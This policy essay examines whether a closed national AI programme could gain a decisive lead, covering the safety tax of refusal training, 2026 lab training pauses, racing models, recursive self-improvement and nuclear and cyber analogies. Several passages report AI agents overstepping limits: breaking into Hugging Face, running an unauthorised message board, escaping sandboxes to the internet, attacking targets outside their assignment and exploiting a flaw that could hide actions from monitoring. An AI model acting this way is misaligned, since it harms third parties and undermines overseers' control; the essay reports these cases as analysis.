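Recent research has concentrated on ability lost in training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this loss by comparing a model's reasoning performance before safety training, J(θ₀), with its performance afterwards, J(θ). The change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and when Δ is negative, its size is the "safety tax".

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Safety Tax*. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. One set of answers, called SafeChain, included long reasoning, while the other gave a short, fixed thought and a refusal. They then measured accuracy on two mathematics tests and one science test, and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

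| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After learning to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After short refusals instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model very safe but less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. Both kinds of training took 15 minutes or less on eight chips, so almost the only drawback was the loss of ability.

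Judging by the slope that Mertens and colleagues found between training compute and exam scores, SafeChain lowered accuracy roughly as much as a 2.4-fold cut in compute would, and the short refusals lowered it roughly as much as a 42-fold cut. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the first cut equals about four months of growth and the second well over a year. These conversions are crude because the slope comes from a different exam.

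The results varied between models. A model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 lost only one point on the science test after SafeChain training, but its harmful answers fell only from 51 to 42 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points without becoming safer, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly. The team that created SafeChain had reported that it improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of their tests.

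Later methods have reduced the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging models worked best in one comparison of several remedies, but still left a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other attempts, such as filtering safety examples written by an existing reasoning model or freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. The method in *SAVeR²* selects moderately difficult examples and uses reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

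A large developer would probably lose less by making its models safe than these experiments suggest, because it can combine safety training with the rest of its training instead of adding 1,000 examples at the end. DeepSeek wrote that the last stage of R1's training was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while refining its reasoning.

A closed programme also has less need than a company for the behaviour Huang and colleagues tested, which was refusing harmful questions from strangers. If its users were all vetted officials, it could leave out much of the training for this. But it would need more assurance that its models would not deceive their operators or exceed their orders, and the burden of providing that assurance could be quite different.

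### The delays of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites this incident and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported the same day in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

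Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on models meant for release. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing Astra six days later.

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. This pause also covered evaluations and internal use with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it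 restarted.

According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report describes the release as cancelled and gives no new date, so the delay has no definite length. A company loses sales when it shelves a release, but it may lose little capability if researchers can still use the work in a successor.

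On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that over the summer it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, so the pause had not stopped its product releases.

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic later moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a longer delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. The company also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called these delays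 "costly".

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says those companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. The table compares the delays with a three-month lead over another US company, the seven-month average lag of Chinese models, and the year that a closed programme might gain by preventing distillation.

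| Delay | Length | Share of 3 months | Share of 7 months | Share of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 15% | 7% | 4% |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| Anthropic, pre-training | at least 42 days | 46% | 20% | 12% |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos | about 4 months | all of it | 57% | 33% |

The last row comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

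The percentages are accurate only if a day of delay is a day of lost progress. The real losses were probably smaller, because each company kept doing other work and could use idle chips for experiments. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's dates because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November schedule. However, Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

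Repeated pauses would matter more than any one of these. A programme that stopped for six weeks every year would lose a seven-month lead over a rival that never stopped in about five years, or in about two and a half years if it stopped for six weeks every six months.

Pauses would also set back a single national project more than they set back the United States now. Two days after OpenAI's September incident, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI lost time to its competitors, but the country's best models kept improving. If a government had merged the two companies, the same incident might have stopped both, unless the project had kept separate teams with separate systems.

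### Why a close race makes teams less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

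Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. If every team starts from the same safety level s, winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

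s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if that is more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. Safety improves when μ is large, since a team then gains little by cutting corners.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
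| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous because teams learn when cutting corners could decide it. But when capability and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and μ is large. At μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner of a larger group is rarely weak.

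When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions, but a large enough lead allows complete safety.

Pooling a country's laboratories would leave fewer teams, but the remaining rivals might be more hostile to each other. With μ = 2 and all capabilities known, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 45 per cent risk of disaster, and two states with an enmity of 1 face 42 per cent. The greater hostility cancels nearly all the benefit of having fewer teams. These values are illustrative, and the model is not based on data. It also draws every team's capability from the same range, so it leaves out the main advantage of having far more chips, a better chance of a large Δ.

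### Whether a closed programme would spend its lead on safety

Anthropic has adopted a rule much like the one in the model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

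The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy supports the view that a leader would be more careful if its lead were secure. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *responsible scaling policy v3* that he pushed for the change. Competition did weaken this safety commitment, although an escape clause had always made it conditional.

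Anthropic then delayed pre-training in November, although its policy did not require the delay and it believed that its US rivals were close behind. OpenAI paused twice in the same race. So a company does not need a large lead to pause briefly. It might need one to pause for six months or a year, which no leading company has yet tried.

A state would also find it hard to apply the rule in Anthropic's policy if its rivals were as secretive as it was. Ignorance of other teams reduces the danger in the racing model, but under the policy it removes the commitment to wait, which applies only when the company has clear evidence that nobody else is close. A government that could not see inside a foreign programme might never have such evidence, and officials would probably prefer to overestimate the rival.

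Secrecy would also make it harder to tell whether a model was safe. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The company's own agents had found other flaws during the September pause, so a closed programme could do a good deal of testing itself, but the METR and Redwood review suggests that it would still miss some problems.

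A state could give a few outsiders security clearance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, which has begun to work with embedded evaluators who are to have employee-like access. A state would find it harder to give such people independence. Anthropic's policy asks that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company and publish their criticisms. A secret programme could not let them publish, and evaluators who objected would have to appeal to the officials running the race. Companies do not set a very high standard, since Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still largely grades its own work and must commission outside reviews only in narrow circumstances.

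Rivalry between states might also restore the competitive pressure that a merger had removed. Amodei calls for a slowdown but rejects a halt to AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A national project would exist largely because its leaders held that view, and those same leaders would have to decide when to stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi raises a related objection to Anthropic's own strategy, arguing that a developer that races so it can set a good example also makes others race.

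Competing US companies at least share a government that can slow them all down together. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Such a law would not put any US company behind the others, but all of them would lose time to China unless Beijing agreed to a similar rule and each side could check that the other was following it.

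## Whether an early lead would grow

A small lead could become a large one if developers use each new model to build the next, the step that Amodei wants to delay. If AI models do much of the research, the developer with the best models can improve them fastest, and the developer with the most chips can run the most copies. A seven-month lead might then widen even if the leader gained no further advantage in money or chips.

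### How AI research could speed itself up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems able to do AI research could start a runaway feedback loop even if the supply of chips stayed the same. The systems they have in mind would handle the whole development cycle, from choosing questions and designing experiments to testing and refining the results.

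Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. Better algorithms let those chips run more AI systems, which find still better algorithms. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

Let r be the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, each takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The first doubling in the table takes six months.

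| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson think the evidence on how quickly research has improved AI algorithms suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. RAND, which uses their estimates, reports that software progress now doubles effective compute about every six months, and that automating the research might plausibly make software progress three to six times faster.

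A runaway loop would eventually run out of improvements to find. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model the process using assumptions about the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, the diminishing returns to many researchers working at once, and r. The diminishing returns to many researchers working at once matter most to a state that relies on its number of chips. If progress rose only with the square root of the number of AI researchers, a state with 12 times as many as its rival would progress about 3.5 times as fast.

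### Experiments need chips too

The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use a lot of compute. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and few chips left for experiments might have plenty of ideas but be unable to tell which ones work. Training a new model from scratch also takes months, however quickly researchers design it.

How serious this is depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. The table compares two simple formulas for research output, both set to 1 at the start. In the first, output is the square root of the product of researchers and compute. In the second, it is the harmonic mean of the two, so a shortage of either limits total output.

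| Researchers and experimental compute | Partly replaceable | Hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the researchers, same compute | 10 | 2 |
| 100 times the researchers, 12 times the compute | 35 | 21 |

With the second formula, a hundredfold increase in researchers barely doubles output, and an unlimited number would do no better. A severe compute bottleneck would therefore slow everyone and make a runaway lead less likely. But it would also favour the state with the most chips, because chips would become more valuable relative to researchers. Having 12 times the compute multiplies output by almost 11 with the second formula, but by only 3.5 with the first.

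Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive. It suggests that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or more cheaply ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

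Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a training run takes 90 days and efficiency rises tenfold, the same chips can produce an equally good model in nine days. However, a developer that wants a better model will probably use some of the gain for a larger run. Experiments may also have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, so the compute each one needs would fall more slowly, or not at all.

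AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI helps improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would fall only by half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a "growth spurt", because progress is fast at first and then stalls until AI can help with the rest. AI research agents will probably help most with tasks where automated checks take little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of new models.

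### How strong the feedback is now

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude did at least large parts under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

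The company based these figures on a scale from Epoch AI and internal records, including Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard way to measure this, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

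We can't infer how much faster research goes from the share of work that Claude leads. If the tasks it leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors try to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. A doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency (r = 1). The loop then sustains itself only if a 4.5-point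 gain at least doubles research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 16-point improvement in Claude models between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If Claude gave them no help at the start, that is a gain of 9 per cent per point. A self-sustaining loop would have needed a roughly tenfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

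This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still triples, r is 2.1. The loop then needs a gain of only about 7 per cent per point, and the gain the engineers reported would exceed that.

Other evidence points the opposite way. The authors consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and in METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain is just over 4 per cent per point, too little on either assumption. Research effort may also now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

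A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still enlarge a lead. In this model with r equal to 1, a developer that permanently doubles all its research inputs eventually becomes twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been. With feedback of 4 per cent per point, it becomes about two and a half times as efficient, and with 9 per cent, about five times. The advantage then levels off. A state that pooled its chips and researchers might therefore gain more from them as AI took over more of the research, even if its lead did not keep growing.

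In Anthropic's tests, its models have become better at making decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat people in 64 per cent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. In a METR survey in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting events) gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was much more confident in May 2026, when he gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

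Faster AI research might improve models more in some fields than in others. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as software and mathematics. A state might gain a large lead in those fields, and perhaps in finding software flaws, while making much slower progress in work that depends on scarce data or human judgement.

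### RAND's model of a growing lead

A lead can also grow through the economy. RAND's researcher Tobias Sytsma built a model of two blocs, a leader and a follower, to find out when it would. He tracks the gap between them in technology (x), in the use of AI across the economy, which he calls deployment (z), and in hardware (h). The gaps are logarithms, so x = 0.5 means that the leader's technology is about 1.65 times as good, and x = 0 means the two are level. When there is enough hardware to run everything the leader wants to deploy, the technology gap changes each year by

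dx/dt = φ + λx + βz

Here φ is a temporary advantage, such as better research organisations. The term λx is the effect of the technology gap on itself. If λ is negative, the follower catches up by copying and doing its own research. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, as in Eth and Davidson's argument. The term βz is what the leader learns from using AI more widely than its rival.

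Better technology also increases deployment, at a rate ρ. Deployment in turn improves the technology, so a lead can grow even when λ is negative. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. With enough hardware, it outweighs catch-up if βρ is greater than λ multiplied by the matching catch-up rate for deployment. For example, if both catch-up rates are −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, the lead grows because βρ is 0.81 and the product of the catch-up rates is 0.04.

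An early lead could also grow through investment. A richer bloc can buy more hardware, which lets it use more AI, learn more and become richer still. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. It works only when hardware limits deployment, but it can widen the gap even if the technology spreads to the follower.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The leader began with an advantage in all three areas that faded after 3 to 24 months. Investment adjusted quickly to better technology in half the runs and slowly in the other half. The table gives the share of runs in which the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's by year 20.

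| Initial advantage | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

About 20 per cent of runs converged, whatever the length of the initial advantage. In the rest, the gap tended to widen, though sometimes very slowly. In runs where the gap was widening but had not reached a hundredfold, the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

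A longer head start made the outcome more extreme but hardly affected whether the gap tended to grow. Doubling the head start from 6 to 12 months raised the share of hundredfold gaps by only four percentage points with fast investment and one with slow investment. If the model is right, the extra months a state might gain by closing its programme matter much less than how strongly being ahead speeds up its further progress.

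Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had self-reinforcing technology. The hardware moat accounted for another 80 runs, and the development flywheel alone for 2. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap alone, mainly because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware. After that, the lead depends on the leader's ability to buy more hardware.

Rivals also have less time to respond if the technology is self-reinforcing. RAND puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs with it took about three years. Sytsma then tested a policy in which the follower waits until the leader is five times richer before trying to restrict the leader's research, hardware and deployment. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without self-reinforcing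 technology, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. Earlier action worked better in both cases.

### Why the results are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λ, which is positive when AI progress reinforces itself, uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50. That range alone made λ positive in about 62 per cent of runs. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Someone who thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would reinforce itself would, using the same two rates, put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 per cent, instead of the 51 per cent in the simulations.

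The upper limit for λ is also questionable. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates and assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the leader's gain does not spread to the follower. This gives 0.53, which he rounds to 0.5. But 0.53 is the amount by which the logarithmic gap, x, would widen each year, whereas the model multiplies λ by x. The two agree only when x is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model gives less growth than the estimate implies for smaller leads and more for larger ones.

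RAND had no historical evidence for β and ρ, so it drew their values from between 0 and 1. The model also sets no upper limit on the gap. Sytsma acknowledges that if the follower caught up faster as it fell further behind, some growing gaps would level off at a very large size.

Sytsma's other assumptions leave out much of what might happen between real states. He assumes that AI can do every job a human can and that the blocs have no allies, and he models trade only indirectly, through the rates at which the follower catches up. He also tested a version in which AI only partly replaces human labour, and found that a lasting economic advantage was still possible, though its timing could change.

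The model also leaves out failures of alignment, misuse and loss of control. A leader that depends on AI researchers to extend its lead would have to trust them or check their work. Anthropic's monitoring system reviewed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August and, according to Mint, blocked about one in 47,000. Some of these may have been false alarms, but any delay for checks or repairs would slow the loop that is supposed to make the lead grow.

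### A closed leader in the model

A state that kept its best models from the public might lead in technology but trail in deployment. None of Sytsma's simulations starts from this position, but his equation can be applied to it. Suppose x is 0.5 and z is −0.5, so the state's technology is 1.65 times as good as its rival's, but the rival gets 1.65 times as much effective labour from people and AI together. Suppose also that the state's temporary advantage, φ, has run out.

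RAND's example of a stable competition uses λ = −0.15 and β = 0.2. The gap then changes by

−0.15 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.175 a year

If the two sides used AI equally, the lead would shrink by only 0.075 a year, and after about 3.7 years the state's technology would still be about a third better than its rival's. If the state's deployment gap stayed at −0.5, its lead would be gone by then.

Self-reinforcing technology would not be enough by itself to make a closed state's lead grow. In RAND's example of an intelligence explosion, λ and β are both 0.1. When x is 0.5 and z is −0.5, the two effects cancel exactly (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0), so the lead stays constant. More generally, when λ is positive and z is negative, the lead grows only if x is greater than β × |z|/λ. That threshold is 0.5 in this example, so the lead would slowly grow if x started at 0.6 and slowly shrink if x started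 at 0.4.

In the meantime, the state would be no richer than its rival, because with fast investment the income gap is x + z, which is zero here. If the state allowed its models to be used in the economy, the deployment gap would start to close at 0.275 a year in the stable example and 0.1 a year in the explosive one.

This application may understate the prospects of a state with a large advantage in compute. In RAND's model, more hardware improves technology only by allowing wider deployment, so the chips a state uses for research have no direct effect. Their effect could be included in φ, but φ fades after at most two years in the simulations. If the state permanently had more research compute than its rival, φ could persist. In the stable example, a φ of 0.175 a year, equivalent to gaining about 19 per cent a year on the rival, would be enough to maintain the lead.

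The result also depends on how much developers learn from deployment. Since a state can replace some of the data that public use would provide, β might be smaller for a closed programme than RAND's examples assume. If β were zero, trailing in deployment would not directly reduce the technology lead, though it would still reduce income.

### Whether gradual progress could be decisive

Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could arise even if AI improved gradually. According to RAND's summary, sceptics reply that imitation, the movement of capital and organisational limits tend to shrink leads when progress is continuous.

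Much of the disagreement depends on whether the follower's delay shrinks when everyone speeds up. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the follower is seven months behind, the leader has about five times as much. If AI research tripled the rate of growth, to 15-fold every four months, and the follower stayed seven months behind, the leader would have about 114 times as much. But if the follower also caught up three times as fast, the delay would shrink to a little over two months, and the leader would again have only five times as much. Faster progress therefore widens the lead only if catching up does not speed up equally. A closed programme would be more likely to widen its lead than an open one, because it could use its best models for research without letting rivals use them too.

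Another reply is that a single project could have more compute than all its competitors together only if it already accounted for a large share of the world's spending, and it would then look more like a coalition of states than a company. Anyone who claims that a much smaller project could win through size alone would have to explain why investors were missing such an enormous opportunity. Kokotajlo answered that the project needs more compute than any single rival, not more than all of them together.

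This objection applies mainly to companies. The critic who made it accepted that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this might take less time if progress accelerated. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was much more likely if a state was involved. If the US government took over the chips of the five largest US owners, it would have more compute than everyone else combined.

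Davidson makes a related argument, reported by RAND, that a country could become dominant simply by growing its economy faster than the rest of the world for long enough. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year. If the country grew by 5 per cent a year, it would take about 170 years to reach 90 per cent of world output. At 30 per cent, it would take about 14 years.

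No large economy has sustained growth anywhere near 30 per cent a year. The country would also have to keep its methods from spreading for those 14 years and use AI throughout its economy, in factories, laboratories and offices as well as in government. A state could begin with a closed programme and open it later, but it would then lose much of its protection against copying.

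## Whether better models would give power over rivals

A lead in models is decisive only if it lets the leader force rivals to accept what they would otherwise fight to prevent, such as losing territory or having a foreign power choose their government. Superior technology often doesn't give a state this power. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. The atomic bomb is a harder test of this claim, because a secret state project built it and no other country had one for the next four years.

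### The atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The Manhattan Project grew out of fear of a rival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium research could lead to a new kind of bomb and that Germany might be building one. By the end of the war the United States had spent about $2 billion, mostly on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. It tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August.

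Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately passed on similar information. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely copied the American design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so the American nuclear monopoly might otherwise have lasted five or six years. Even with the stolen design, Soviet engineers needed much of the four years after 1945 to find uranium ore, build reactors and develop a plutonium industry.

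Washington misjudged how long it had. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

Even when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. It had only about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, with few aircraft able to carry them, while the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded to the blockade with an airlift.

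Political limits mattered too. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours in a March 2026 interview that US leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive strike. He said they also did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

The rival needed four years to catch up (D), and the leader needed longer than that to turn its lead into a decisive advantage (U). A country that had built hundreds of bombs by 1947 and was willing to use them might have gained more from its monopoly, so this case does not show that such a lead can never be decisive.

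### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI lead would probably be shorter than the four years in which only the United States had the atomic bomb. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the bomb spread slowly because its materials are scarce, although the physics has been in textbooks for decades. AI developers can buy their materials commercially and read about many of the methods. China's shortage of advanced chips suggests that he underestimates how well a government can restrict the hardware, but no AI developer has kept a lead for close to four years.

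AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually. A state with the second-best model therefore still has most of the strategic value that the leader has, unless a small difference in capability decides the contest.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), Gibbons compares how people guard nuclear weapons and AI. The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, while AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely as possible. Gibbons also objects that a few unelected chief executives decide when to release powerful models. A closed state programme would largely remove both differences, because it would guard its models more like warheads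 and, in a democracy, an elected government would decide how to use them.

It could not change the fact that AI agents, unlike nuclear weapons, act on their own. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Gibbons concludes that surety looks much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI.

### Cyber operations

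Models already show more measurable skill at hacking than at anything else that could give a state power over its rivals. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, the best US models completed most of an attack on a simulated company network. A state with millions of chips could run many such attacks at once.

Success in a simulation does not show that a model could disable a military network. The designers of a simulation normally make sure an attack can succeed, and a model that fails can start again, whereas a real defender might notice the failed attempt and fix the weakness. Winter-Levy adds that an attacker cannot safely rehearse against a rival's nuclear command system, because the rehearsal might look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to practise on a copy, which could be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. The attacker would also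 need to stay undetected inside the real network for a long time.

A state might also struggle to control its models. In the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. If an agent entered a nuclear power's early-warning network this way during a crisis, it might cause the war its operators were trying to avoid.

Cyber advantages also tend to fade. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites tests in which the publicly available GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. A closed programme could hide its discoveries for longer, but once it used a software flaw, the victim could find and repair it. A large cyber lead is therefore better suited to a single surprise attack than to years of pressure. Winter-Levy considers even "extremely mixed" a generous description of the record of coercing nuclear states through sanctions, cyberattacks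 and information campaigns.

### What dominating a nuclear state would require

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The claim that better models would let a state dominate one of them needs four premises:

1. A nuclear state can refuse demands on vital matters for as long as it can retaliate.

2. Advanced AI would let the leader destroy or block almost all of that retaliation.

3. The leader could field the necessary weapons and sensors before the rival adapted.

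4. The leader would trust the result enough to attack, or the rival would believe that it might.

The record since 1945 supports the claim that a nuclear state can refuse a stronger rival's demands. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider the threat of retaliation central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Winter-Levy notes that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over the issues Russia cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still cannot force it to comply on the issues it cares about most.

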